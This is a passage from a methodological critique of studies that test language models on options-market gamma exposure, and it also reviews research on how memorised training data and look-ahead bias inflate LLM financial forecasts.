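The input may well contain some predictive signal. Maurer (2026), in *Dealer Gamma Exposure and Overnight Gap Risk*, tested whether dealer gamma in S&P 500 options helps to forecast the size of overnight price jumps. The forecasts were out of sample, meaning for data not used to fit the model, and they had to improve on a benchmark that combined HAR, which is built from past volatility, with a measure of corporate credit. Gamma helped only when the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, was low. On stressed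 days, the benchmark already contained the signal. Maurer also corrected for running a hundred tests. These findings don't conflict with Regan and Xie's result, but that result would need to hold up in the same kind of comparison. They also suggest that any signal is narrow and easy to lose by averaging over all days.

### Flagged days that were calmer than the rest

The follow-up, *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning*, did compare flagged days with unflagged ones, to check for p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. The researchers reasoned that if they had unwittingly selected days with dramatic moves, the flagged days should have wider trading ranges than a random sample of unflagged days. Instead, range expansion was 33% less common on flagged days, a lift of 0.67 (p = 0.033).

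The follow-up paper presents the narrow ranges as confirmation that the model detects dampening, in which dealers' hedging holds volatility down. But the first paper predicted amplification. It listed range expansion among the outcomes that confirm a detection, and it recommended the detections to risk managers as early warnings of volatility. The follow-up also says, a few pages earlier, that negative gamma exposure makes moves larger. Ranges can't test the theory if both wide and narrow ones count as confirmation.

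The result answers the narrow accusation that the researchers picked volatile days, but it undermines the prediction they were defending. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that 91.1% of 0DTE detections led to a range above 1%, because a lift of 0.67 would then mean that 136% of comparison days had a range that large.

If the 0.67 is real, the model's answers do contain information about the next day's range, but with the sign reversed, so a warning of amplification points to a somewhat narrower range. That would fit the evidence that dealers were usually long gamma in these options. The answers could then be useful, but the model's explanation of what dealers were doing would be wrong.

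The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The paper compares "519 detection days" with 100 days without a detection, but the sample has only 242 days. The 519 figure counts detections, not distinct days, so many days must appear two or three times. The model left 74 days unflagged for gamma positioning, 79 for pinning and 54 for 0DTE hedging, so no single framing has 100 unflagged days. Unless some came from outside 2024, the comparison group must contain repeats or days that the model flagged under another framing. The chi-squared test behind the p-value treats every entry as a separate observation. If each day was counted about three times, a crude correction divides the test statistic of 4.53 by three, which raises p to about 0.22.

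### An answer key with the hedging backwards

The model's explanation scores look even better than its detection scores. Regan and Xie report that it specified WHO, WHOM and WHAT correctly in 100% of detections, against a target of 90%. They take this as evidence that the model understands the mechanism rather than merely recognising a pattern.

The paper's model answer for WHAT says that dealers with negative gamma "must sell rallies and buy dips to maintain delta neutrality, amplifying volatility". That describes dealers with positive gamma, and the paper's introduction makes the same mistake. Even ordinary market reports, such as Kitco's *Bullish options plays set to boost S&P 500 gyrations around 7,000 level* (2025), give the correct version.

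If the model described short-gamma hedging correctly, its answers contradicted the answer key and a strict marker should have failed them. If it repeated the key's version, the marker passed answers that get the mechanism backwards. A perfect score is possible in either case only if the marking was lenient enough to ignore which way dealers trade, perhaps by checking only that the answer mentions dealers, hedging and volatility. But without the direction of the trades, an answer can't explain why negative gamma should make the market more volatile instead of less.

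The format also helped the model considerably. It had a WHO field to fill in, whether or not there was an actor to name, and even the neutral prompt contained the term "net gamma exposure" (GEX). Many explainers for traders pair that term with dealers, forced hedging and amplified moves. Regan and Xie argue that once the date and ticker are gone, "only genuine structural understanding" lets a model detect the pattern. But a model could also get from "negative GEX" to "dealers must hedge, which amplifies volatility" by repeating an explanation it had already read. Textbook knowledge is useful and relying on it isn't cheating, but giving the textbook explanation for a negative value isn't much evidence of reasoning from the numbers.

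A test could separate the two by keeping the numbers and removing the vocabulary, or by flipping the sign on half of the snapshots and checking whether the described trades flip too. A model that understands hedging should describe dealers as buying into rallies under one sign and selling into them under the other.

### Twelve days out of thirteen

*Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* adds an experiment that partly removes the vocabulary. The researchers gave the model the raw option chain, with figures for each strike but no precalculated gamma exposure. The model detected dealer hedging 92.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% when it was given the usual summary figures. The researchers conclude that adding up gamma across strikes discards information the model can use, and they connect this with Hayek's argument that a central summary can't capture knowledge dispersed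 among many people.

The two percentages are 12 out of 13 dates and 8 out of 13, so the advantage of 30.8 percentage points amounts to four more days on which the model's answer was yes. Because both versions used the same dates, the significance of the difference depends on how often their answers differed. If the raw chain gained four days and lost none, an exact test gives p = 0.125. If it gained five and lost one, which would produce the same totals, p is about 0.22. Neither would normally count as significant, and the paper doesn't explain how the 13 dates were chosen.

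A larger sample wouldn't fix the other problem, which also affects the main study. If these dates come from the 242, the formula gives negative gamma exposure on every one, so a higher detection rate just means more yes answers. The model could be giving more of them because it reads the option chain skillfully, or because it is more likely to answer yes when its prompt is long and full of option data.

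A sum discards information. Two chains with the same total can have their gamma in quite different places, and a trader would want to know where. But the follow-up also describes the model as reconstructing dealer positions "from first principles", and the raw chain doesn't contain enough information for that. Both the model and the formula depend on an assumption about which side dealers are on, and the model presumably learned it from the same literature.

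The model named market makers as WHO and explained the hedging mechanism on all 13 dates, although it reported the pattern on only 12. On the remaining date it explained a pattern it hadn't detected, as we would expect if its explanations came from what it already knew about the topic rather than from the data. It identified WHOM correctly on 11 dates, or 84.6%, which is below the 90% target.

The follow-up nevertheless advises firms that use language models to give them raw data instead of summaries, and says this should also help with credit risk, bond portfolios and equity research. The advice may turn out to be good, but it is currently based on four answers about one fund.

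## What does the test on 30-day windows measure?

In the single-day test, "no" was never the right answer. *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* partly fixes this by asking the model whether gamma exposure stayed mostly on one side of zero for 30 trading days in a row. In many windows it didn't, so the right answer is "no".

The researchers gave 1,412 real windows from 2020 to 2025 and 809 synthetic control windows to OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering. In separate runs of 223 windows per year, the model reported a "persistent regime" in 81.2% of the 2024 windows and 12.1% of the 2020 windows. The prompt contains a rule that would produce this gap of 69.1 percentage points without any reasoning about market structure, though the researchers take the gap as evidence of such reasoning.

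### The rule in the prompt

The researchers print the prompt in full, which makes the test much easier to judge. The market data consist of 30 lines, running from something like "Day T-29: +3.42B" to "Day T+0: −12.18B". There are no prices, strikes or flip points. The rest of the prompt explains how dealers hedge and sets three conditions for a persistent regime:

- At least 21 of the 30 days (70%) have the same sign.
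- The average size of the daily figures, ignoring their signs, is above $5 billion.
- The sign changes at most five times.

The prompt then spells out the work. The model has to count the positive days, count the negative days, divide the larger count by 30, average the sizes, count the sign changes and compare each result with its threshold. It must include all these numbers in its answer, and it must use the thresholds "rather than subjective judgment". (The researchers also tell it to expect regimes in 30–50% of windows. It evidently put the thresholds first, since neither year's rate falls in that range.)

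Take a made-up series of ten days, in billions of dollars, and keep the limits as they are:

−8, −6, −9, +2, −7, −11, −5, −4, −10, +1

Eight of the ten days are negative, which is 80%. The sizes add up to 63, so the average is 6.3. The sign changes three times: going into the fourth day, coming out of it, and going into the last. All three conditions hold, and the answer is "persistent negative". If every number were half as large, the average would be 3.15 and the answer would be "low conviction", one of the prompt's two labels for a rejection. A few lines of Python do the same job:

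```python
n = len(gex)
negative = sum(x < 0 for x in gex)
share = max(negative, n - negative) / n
size = sum(abs(x) for x in gex) / n
flips = sum(a * b < 0 for a, b in zip(gex, gex[1:]))
persistent = share >= 0.7 and size > 5 and flips <= 5
```

Nothing in this code concerns dealers or options. It would happily find a persistent regime in a list of winter temperatures.

To check whether the gap between 2020 and 2024 depended on their choice of thresholds, the researchers tried 45 combinations, and the gap stayed above 50 points in 40 of them. They made "no new LLM queries" and applied the new thresholds to figures they had already stored for each window, so this was a sensible check of the rule but not a test of the model.

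The researchers' audit of the model's reasoning has a similar problem. In 50 randomly chosen detections, the model got the share of same-sign days right 98% of the time, the average size 96% and the number of sign changes 100%. This shows that the model can do the arithmetic, but the code would get 100% on all three. The prompt also includes a scale for confidence, which assigns 90–100 to windows with at least 25 same-sign days and no more than two sign changes, and less than 50 to windows with fewer than 18 same-sign days. The model's confidence rose with the share of same-sign days (a correlation of 0.72) and fell with the number of sign changes (−0.71), as it would if the model followed the scale.

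So the test measures how well o4-mini follows instructions and does sums on 30 numbers. It does both well. Neither is a forecast, because the window ends at Day T+0 and the answer key comes from the same 30 numbers. The researchers suggest that risk desks could use the classification as a "leading indicator" of unstable volatility, but none of the study's five phases measures what volatility did after a window ended. (The 91.2% accuracy in the abstract comes from the single-day study, and one version of that study's own table puts the overall success rate at 41.6%.)

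Hiding the dates also matters much less here than in the single-day test, because knowing that a window comes from March 2020 doesn't help a model count the minus signs in it. The researchers argue that if detection survives anonymisation, it can't come from memory. They are probably right in this case, as they would be about any long addition.

### Why 2024 scores higher than 2020

The multi-year run gives the results by year:

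| Year | Windows | Accepted | Rate | Average size of GEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 213 | 26 | 12.2% | $3.0 billion |
| 2021 | 241 | 9 | 3.7% | $4.9 billion |
| 2022 | 244 | 79 | 32.4% | $5.5 billion |
| 2023 | 228 | 46 | 20.2% | $9.6 billion |
| 2024 | 241 | 241 | 100% | $20.3 billion |
| 2025 | 245 | 245 | 100% | $19.0 billion |

The researchers argue that the sixfold difference in scores between the two eras shows selectivity, because a model relying on memorised associations or universal patterns would have scored about the same in both. But a fixed threshold is also selective. The researchers acknowledge that the second condition nearly separates the two years on its own, since almost all the 2020 windows average less than $5 billion and almost all the 2024 windows average more.

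The gap is therefore a property of the data. Gamma exposure, estimated with the open-interest formula, was far larger in 2024. Part of the increase is mechanical, because the same number of contracts struck near the current price produces a larger dollar figure when the fund's price is higher. That effect is far too small to explain a sevenfold rise, and the growth of same-day options may well have contributed. The researchers describe this only as a coincidence in time with a plausible mechanism, and they list interest rates and the growth of passive investing among the alternative explanations.

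### What the controls can catch

The synthetic windows come in three kinds. "Transitional" windows have more than eight sign changes, "low-magnitude" windows average less than $3 billion, and "shuffled" windows are real ones with their days in random order.

| Control | Accepted, 2024 | Accepted, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 0 of 32 | 0 of 223 |
| Low-magnitude | 0 of 54 | 0 of 223 |
| Shuffled | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 27 of 223 (12.1%) |

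The zeros are less impressive than they look because the prompt lists, in nearly these words, "more than seven sign changes" and "an average below $3 billion" as grounds for a confidence score under 50. It adds that such windows are not persistent regimes. Every window in the first two groups clearly fits one of those descriptions. Windows with six sign changes, or an average of $4.8 billion, would have better tested whether the model applies the rule accurately, though not whether it understands dealers.

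The researchers had expected that the shuffled windows might behave differently, and they describe this control as a diagnostic with no pass mark. They think that gamma exposure in 2024 was so one-sided that the order of the days hardly mattered, and that the 2020 regimes were "more sensitive to permutation". They take the fivefold difference between the two acceptance rates as support.

The first half of that reading follows from the rule. Shuffling can't change how many days are negative or how large the figures are on average, so it can only affect the limit on sign changes. If only two days in a window have the minority sign, as in the made-up series above, the sign can change at most four times, and the window passes in any order. With three such days, about 64% of random orders produce six sign changes and fail. A shuffled window that still meets all three conditions isn't really a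 false positive, because "yes" is the correct answer under the prompt's definition.

The second half of that claim is wrong. The model accepted 27 of 223 windows from 2020 both before and after shuffling. The accepted windows had the same sign on all 30 days, so reordering could not have changed them. For 2024, the model accepted 81.2% of real windows over the full year, or 71.2% in an earlier run on the first quarter, and 61.1% after shuffling. If either year was sensitive to the order of the days, it was 2024. The fivefold difference between the two years' acceptance rates after shuffling was mostly present before shuffling.

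This also limits what the test could show about forecasting. The rule barely distinguishes dealers who turned short gamma yesterday from dealers who were short a month ago and have since turned long, though the difference presumably matters for tomorrow's volatility.

### Agreement with a statistical model

The researchers compared o4-mini with a standard method, the two-state Markov-switching model. It assumes that a series switches between two hidden states, each with its own average and spread, and estimates which state each day belongs to. The researchers fitted it to SPY's daily returns for 2020 and 2024, and to the daily GEX figures for 2024. They labelled each window by the state that most of its days were in, and counted the steadier state as the "regime".

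They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On the GEX series, the two methods agreed on 84.2% of windows. Since o4-mini accepted 81.0% of the windows and the statistical model accepted 65.2%, the agreement expected by chance is 59.4%. This gives a kappa of 0.61. On returns, kappa was 0.05 for 2020 and −0.18 for 2024, so agreement there was no better than chance.

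The researchers conclude that o4-mini bases its answers on dealer positioning and isn't simply detecting volatility. The prompt contained no returns, so the model could hardly have been detecting volatility in them. The kappa of 0.61 shows that two procedures applied to the same numbers tend to give similar answers, which is reassuring but not much evidence of reasoning. The natural benchmark was the three-threshold rule in code. To check the model's arithmetic, the researchers had already calculated the inputs for that rule, which are the share, size and sign changes for each window. They don't report a kappa for that comparison, but their audit suggests it would be close to 1.

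On the GEX series, both methods accepted 144 windows and both rejected 42. o4-mini accepted the remaining 35, and the statistical model rejected them. The researchers attribute the disagreements to windows that o4-mini's stricter criteria ruled out, but o4-mini rejected no window that the statistical model accepted.

The other surprising result fits the hedging theory better. The model fitted to 2024 returns put 194 windows in the calm state and 28 in the turbulent one. All 28 turbulent windows were among the 180 that o4-mini accepted as persistent regimes, and all 42 that it rejected were calm. This is the only comparison in the 30-day study between o4-mini's answers and actual market prices. However, it uses volatility from the same 30 days, not afterwards, and the 28 turbulent windows could easily come from a single volatile period.

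### Why 223 windows are closer to eight

Each window begins one trading day after the last, so neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days. The same two turbulent weeks can therefore appear in dozens of windows.

Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, works out what this kind of overlap does to averages. Suppose each day's value is completely independent of the others. The averages of two windows of W days, starting h days apart, still have a correlation of

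$$\frac{W - h}{W}$$

as long as h is no larger than W. For neighbouring 30-day windows that is 29/30, or about 0.97, and it reaches zero only when the windows no longer overlap. Two of the three conditions in the prompt use averages of this sort (the share of negative days is an average of ones and zeros). Real gamma exposure also tends to persist from one day to the next, which ties the windows together even more closely.

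The headline p-value for the difference between 2020 and 2024, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵², comes from Fisher's exact test, which treats all 446 windows as independent. But a year of about 250 trading days holds only eight non-overlapping 30-day windows. With eight windows per year, seven accepted in 2024 and one in 2020, the same test would give p = 0.01. If six were accepted in 2024, p would be 0.04.

Eight may be slightly too low, because overlapping windows carry some extra information. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in banking, where risk models use a year of overlapping ten-day returns. The 250 overlapping returns cover about 25 separate ten-day blocks. For one common estimate of large losses, and with returns that follow a bell curve, they were about as precise as 57 independent observations.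 If the same ratio held here, which is far from certain, a year of 30-day windows would be worth about 19 independent observations.

The gain can also be smaller than that. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018) found in *Long-Horizon Predictability* that overlapping returns add only a little evidence when researchers predict returns over long horizons. Even after the usual statistical adjustments for overlap, the results looked far more significant than they were. The 30-day study makes no adjustment. Its confidence interval for 2024, 75.8% to 86.1%, comes from resampling individual windows, which ignores the overlap and makes the interval too narrow. Lee recommends resampling the underlying daily series and rebuilding the windows from it.

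The researchers describe the 42 rejected windows from 2024 as an 18.8% "principled rejection" rate and attribute them to sign changes in February and March. Because the windows overlap, these rejections may amount to one episode that appeared in successive windows for several weeks.

Gamma exposure averaged $3 billion in 2020 and $20 billion in 2024, a large difference on any reasonable test. But a tiny p-value would only be evidence about gamma exposure in those years, and the six lines of code would have produced the same p-value.

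### Two versions of 2024

It isn't clear which data the model received for 2024. It accepted 181 of 223 windows in the full-year run and 241 of 241 in the multi-year run, and the researchers don't explain why the figures differ.

In the first paper by Regan and Xie, gamma exposure was negative on all 242 days. That is consistent with the multi-year run, because practically every window in such a series should pass the rule, but not with the full-year run, where the rejected windows had six to ten sign changes.

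Even if the ten extra days in the 252-day full-year run were all positive, they couldn't explain the conflict. The first paper has data for all 64 trading days in the fourth quarter, and every one is negative. Yet the follow-up's example of a typical accepted window from that quarter has only 27 negative days out of 30.

The window sizes don't match across runs either. Windows average about $31 billion in the full-year run and $20.3 billion in the multi-year run. Rejected windows average $31.8 billion in the full-year run but $5.9 billion in the run on the first quarter alone. Yet the researchers place the full-year run's rejections in February and March, which are also in the first quarter.

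The most likely explanation is that the phases used different daily series for the same fund and year, perhaps because the researchers included different strikes or expiry dates. A change in the model's behaviour is less likely, because the model was applying a fixed rule and made few mistakes. The code and results are public, so comparing the input files could probably settle this. For now, the gap between 2020 and 2024 is either 69 or 88 points, depending on which 2024 figure is correct.

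## Could a model be remembering outcomes instead of forecasting them?

Memory is unlikely to explain the results of the 30-day test, but a correct forecast for a day before the training cutoff could come from either the snapshot or training data about that day.

### Why the answers alone can't settle it

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that no amount of questioning the model can separate the two. Suppose a researcher asks a question Q as of some past date t, such as whether the S&P 500 will rise tomorrow. Call the model $M_{\text{all}}$, because it learned from text written both before and after t. The researcher would rather question $M_t$, which the same training procedure would have produced from text available at t. Nobody has built that model, so:

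$$\text{wanted: } M_t(Q) \qquad\qquad \text{observed: } M_{\text{all}}(Q)$$

If $M_{\text{all}}$ answers "up" and the market did rise, $M_t$ might also have answered "up", which would be skill. Or $M_t$ might have answered "down", and $M_{\text{all}}$ recalled the rise. The researcher sees the same "up" in both cases. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because it could be a real forecast that failed or an imitation of what forecasters were saying at the time, which is also in the training text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this non-identification, because every possible value of $M_t(Q)$ is compatible with the observed answer.

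This worst-case result proves that a model's outputs don't determine whether it is remembering or forecasting, but it doesn't make the two explanations equally likely. If a model can't give an obscure company's share price when asked directly, recall becomes a less plausible source of its forecasts. Still, Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a failed recall test is weak evidence that the memory is absent, since another prompt might bring it out. A recall test therefore sets only a lower limit on what the model has stored.

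The problem goes away when $M_t$ and $M_{\text{all}}$ would give the same answer. A rule of thumb is to ask whether an analyst's answer would change if they learned what happened next. Learning about the 2008 financial crisis might change how an analyst judges the tone of a 2007 article about housing, but it wouldn't change a word count or a figure that a company reported.

By this rule, reading the sign of a gamma estimate is safe, but making a forecast is not. A looser question, such as whether a day's data show "structural market mechanics", is probably unsafe too, because knowing that a crash followed could affect what counts as a pattern.

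### Telling a model to ignore the future

The simplest remedy is to tell the model something like "use only data before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, told it to use nothing from after 2010, and checked whether each answer was on the correct side of 2.5%, a level that growth exceeds about half the time. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% of quarters after it. In a separate test on quarters after its training cutoff, it was right for 40%.

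The 98.0% comes from a version that put the instruction only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When the researchers also put it in the question, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 9 of the other 13. So the instruction can change what the model does, but a model that declines to answer may still remember the outcome. The 40% is also uncertain, since it covers six quarters at most.

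A test on daily closing values of the S&P 500 supports the same conclusion with much more data. For each date, the researchers told the model to use no knowledge from after the previous day. The model's average error was 0.8% for dates before its real knowledge cutoff and 17% for dates after it. Without the instruction, the errors were 0.6% and 17%.

### How well models remember market numbers

GPT-4o has also memorized volatility data. Given only a date, it produced month-end values of the VIX volatility index with an average error of 0.34% for the nine years before its cutoff and 21% after it. A volatility forecast for those nine years could therefore be mostly recall.

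Some scores can also miss a model's memory of outcomes. When the prompt included the S&P 500's previous two closes, as a forecasting prompt normally would, the model got the direction of the day's move right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it. The average error differed much less, at 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. Yesterday's price is usually within a percent or so of today's, so copying it gives a small error with or without memory.

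*NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) tested newer models on a standard academic series, the monthly return of the US stock market above the return on Treasury bills. The models received the name of the series and the month, and had to reply with a number. The correlation between their answers and the true values was 0.99 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.57 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's answers were within a quarter of a percentage point of the true return 60% of the time.

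A model might get a high correlation by guessing sensibly, so Kotawala ran several controls:

- **Related series.** Asked about less famous series from the same library, such as the return of small companies minus that of large ones, no model came within a quarter point more than 15% of the time. A general knack for plausible returns should have worked about as well on these.
- **Invented series.** The three Claude models declined all 180 questions about made-up series. Five models from other companies gave a number for 295 of 300, so a confident figure from one of those is not a sign of memory by itself.
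- **Old months.** For 1926–1965, which the training text presumably covers more thinly, the correlation fell to 0.50 for Opus and 0.31 for Sonnet.
- **Recent months.** For 14 months from January 2025, Opus answered 8 and Sonnet 3, and both declined the rest. The answers they gave were accurate, though three months are too few to say much about Sonnet.

Kotawala also trained a small open model on an invented monthly series. When each value had appeared 20 times in the training text, the model reproduced all 30 tested values exactly. When each value had appeared five times, the model's stated answers were useless, but it still ranked the true value first among the candidates 67% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. This supports the warning about failed recall tests, because the model had stored information that direct questions didn't reveal.

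Kotawala named a month, gave Sonnet no data or news, and asked it to rate investor sentiment towards US shares from −1 to +1. Over 77 months, the ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the market's return. The correlation fell to 0.02 after Kotawala statistically removed the part of the ratings that the returns Sonnet recalled could explain.

That fall is weaker evidence of recall than it looks. Sonnet's recalled returns match the true ones almost perfectly, so removing them is nearly the same as removing the true returns. The same procedure would also cut the correlation to about 0.04 for a forecaster whose ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with returns but did not depend on Sonnet's recall. The prompt is better evidence. It contained nothing to forecast from, so the 0.74 had to come from training.

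The link between ratings and true returns may not have come from remembered returns, however. For 1926–1965 the ratings rose with true returns about as steeply as before, even though Sonnet recalled those returns poorly. Kotawala attributes this to general knowledge of periods such as the Great Depression, which can give a model hindsight even if it doesn't remember the returns. Kotawala limits the finding to this one prompt and expects less leakage in forecasting systems where the model isn't asked for the market's return.

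### How much memory inflates a forecast

To estimate how much memory improves a forecast, Gao and colleagues measured recall separately. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a December 2023 cutoff, whether each of 91,357 headlines was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. A second prompt gave only the company and the next trading date and asked whether the shares went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The recall score is the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down".

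Kodak's score is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020, the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given just the name and the date, the model assigned "up" a probability of 99.99%.

Across all the headlines, a one-step improvement in the rating, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a 0.141% higher return the next day when the recall score was zero and a 0.303% higher return when it was one. The average effect was 0.21%, so about a third of it would disappear if every headline had a recall score of zero.

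That third may be too high. Models tend to remember dramatic days, and average recall in this sample peaked in 2020. On such days, good news may be followed by bigger gains whether or not the model remembers the outcome. The check on 2024 headlines can't rule this out, because recall was practically zero for all of them, leaving no remembered days to compare. But the ratings do contain something besides memory, since a one-step improvement in 2024 went with a 0.436% higher return, about double the earlier average. Anyone who simply compared results before and after the cutoff would have concluded that memory made the forecasts worse.

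Yan and colleagues had different models rate the same 61,290 headlines. They used DatedGPT, a series of twelve small models, each trained from scratch on web pages collected up to a given year from 2013 to 2024. The model from the year before each headline rated it, and so did the 2024 model, whose training text covered the outcomes. They repeated the comparison with two other date-limited families, PIT and ChronoGPT. The returns below are in basis points for a one-standard-deviation improvement in the rating, and the Sharpe ratios are for a portfolio that buys shares with good news and bets against those with bad news.

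| Model family | Return, date-limited | Return, 2024 model | Sharpe, date-limited | Sharpe, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| ChronoGPT | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

For DatedGPT, hindsight added 4.7 basis points, or about 17%, and raised the Sharpe ratio by 14%. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (t = 10.65), which is the extra return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two models' ratings. This is strong evidence that the later model's extra information helps, but it doesn't mean that memory nearly doubled the forecast. ChronoGPT showed no significant premium, though its ratings barely predicted returns.

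The 2024 model could also do better because it learned from better text. Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the date-limited PIT models performed about equally well in every year after 2014.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) reports much bigger effects. In its test, language models managed a portfolio of five famous technology stocks over two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. Buying and holding the five stocks returned about 25% in each period. The table shows each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points.

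| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large (January 2020 cutoff) | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models had training text covering 2021 and little or none covering late 2024, so their sharp decline is what we would expect if they were remembering outcomes. But random trading, which doesn't use memory, also fell by 10 points. The test used five stocks and one period on each side of the cutoff, so luck and market conditions could explain much of the models' declines. Pitinf-Large, a commercial date-limited model, performed steadily across both periods, but it did about as well as a rule that buys whatever has risen most in the past three months.

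Estimates of how much measured skill comes from memory therefore range from a modest share to most of it. Some of the spread probably reflects model size. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and in Kotawala's tests larger models from the same company remembered more, so the 17% could be too low for a leading model. However, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report in *MemGuard-Alpha* that ChronoGPT's developers compared it with a much larger conventional model on news-based returns, found similar Sharpe ratios and judged the bias modest.

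### From headlines to market snapshots

Most of this evidence comes from news about named companies on known dates. An anonymised snapshot omits both the names and the dates, so it would be wrong to reduce a snapshot study's results by 17% or a third.

Removing names and dates from the data doesn't remove the prices from the model's memory. GPT-4o's recall was much better for large companies and indices than for small companies. For the decade before its cutoff, its average error on month-end share prices was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest. A snapshot of SPY with the price left in is about the worst case, because SPY is one of the best-remembered assets in the world and the price is a clue to the date. A snapshot that contains only gamma figures is safer, since far fewer people write about those than about the level of the S&P 500.

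Whether the model in Regan and Xie's single-day study could have remembered outcomes depends largely on which model they used. If it has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, all 242 days of 2024 came after its training data ended, and anonymisation was hardly necessary. If its training data ran into 2025, that data may have covered every one of those days.

### Testing only on new data

Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend judging forecasts on dates after the model's training cutoff. This works for any model and requires little except time, but the samples are small. Researchers often report a long test on old data and a short one on new data as a check. If the two accuracies are similar, they conclude that memory played no part. With 17 months of new data, though, coin flips would get at least 11 months right about one time in six. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sensibly conclude that new data should be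 the main test if there are enough of them, and that comparing the two accuracies proves little if there aren't.

Trading results need even more data. Roy and colleagues built a filter to discard signals that a model had probably memorised. They estimate that confirming an effect of the size they observed would take about 862 trading days, and they had 277. That is nearly three and a half years, by which time most people will have stopped using the model. (The filter didn't work either. Its memory scores mostly picked up differences between models, and after a correction for that they were close to chance. The paper withdraws an earlier version's claim of large trading gains.)

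The model's knowledge also has to end at its stated cutoff. Opus's accurate answers for eight months after January 2025 show how hard it can be to tell where a model's knowledge ends, so it is worth running a recall test on the new dates before using them.

Web access can defeat the precaution by letting a model look up the outcome. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about Tesla in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched for pages from before 24 March 2026 but received one dated 2 July with the actual second-quarter deliveries. The paper's own benchmark replaces the web with a frozen database that records when each version of a document became available. On this benchmark, Astra, which also did much of the grading, scored 68.1 out of 100 overall but 52.5 on forecasting and modelling tasks.

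### Training models that stop earlier

Researchers can test a date-limited model on past events it hasn't seen, so they don't have to wait for new ones. DatedGPT's series of models allows eleven years of such tests, including the crash of 2020. Each model took about 2,000 hours to train on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, and a university can afford that much computing.

The drawback is that such models are less capable. DatedGPT rates headlines well, but its 2024 version scores 23.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. If it failed to forecast volatility from a table of option data, that would be weak evidence about what a leading model could do.

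Building a leading model with an old cutoff is another matter. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, argue that the cost would be prohibitive and that there may not be enough old text, since much of what large models learn from is recent. They propose suppressing the later knowledge instead. They tune one small model on material to forget and another on material to keep, then use the difference between them to adjust the large model's scores for each possible next word:

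$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{large model} + \alpha\,(\text{keep} - \text{forget})$$

Here α sets the strength of the correction. In the reported tests, this method sharply reduced a model's recall of company mergers and left its general abilities almost intact. However, the correction becomes noise if the small models expect an answer in a different format. The non-identification argument also applies again, because the later knowledge is still inside the large model and a researcher who sees only the outputs can't tell how much it still affects them.

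Commercial date-limited models such as Pitinf-Large, which has more than 500 billion parameters, may eventually be both capable and free of training data from after their cutoff dates. But outsiders can't inspect their training data, and a recall test that finds nothing wouldn't prove that the cutoff held. For now, evidence that a leading model can forecast from market snapshots has to come mainly from days after its cutoff, and each new model starts with no such days to test.

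## Does hiding names and dates stop a model from recognising the data?

If anonymisation worked, researchers could test a leading model on decades of old market data instead of waiting for new data from after its training cutoff. But the numbers that remain can make a trading day recognisable, just as the details left in a record often make a person easy to find after their name is removed. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans, and notes that a few locations or card payments can be just as revealing.

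### How numbers identify a day

The price level is the most obvious clue. Suppose a snapshot replaces SPY's name with "INDEX_1" and hides the date, but keeps the price of $485. A model could guess from the size of the gamma figures that "INDEX_1" is the S&P 500 fund. In 2024, SPY closed between $480 and $490 only from about 19 January to 1 February, so the price narrows the date within that year to about two weeks.

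Knowing the rough date helps a model forecast volatility much more than direction. The model would need the exact day to recall whether the market rose the next day. For volatility, it may only need to recognise a calm stretch in early 2024 or the panic of March 2020, because calm days tend to follow calm days and volatile days tend to follow volatile ones.

Working out the date doesn't help a model forecast if its training text ends before then. For example, $485 is higher than any price SPY had reached by October 2023. A model with a cutoff that month could tell that the price came from a later date, but it wouldn't know what happened next.

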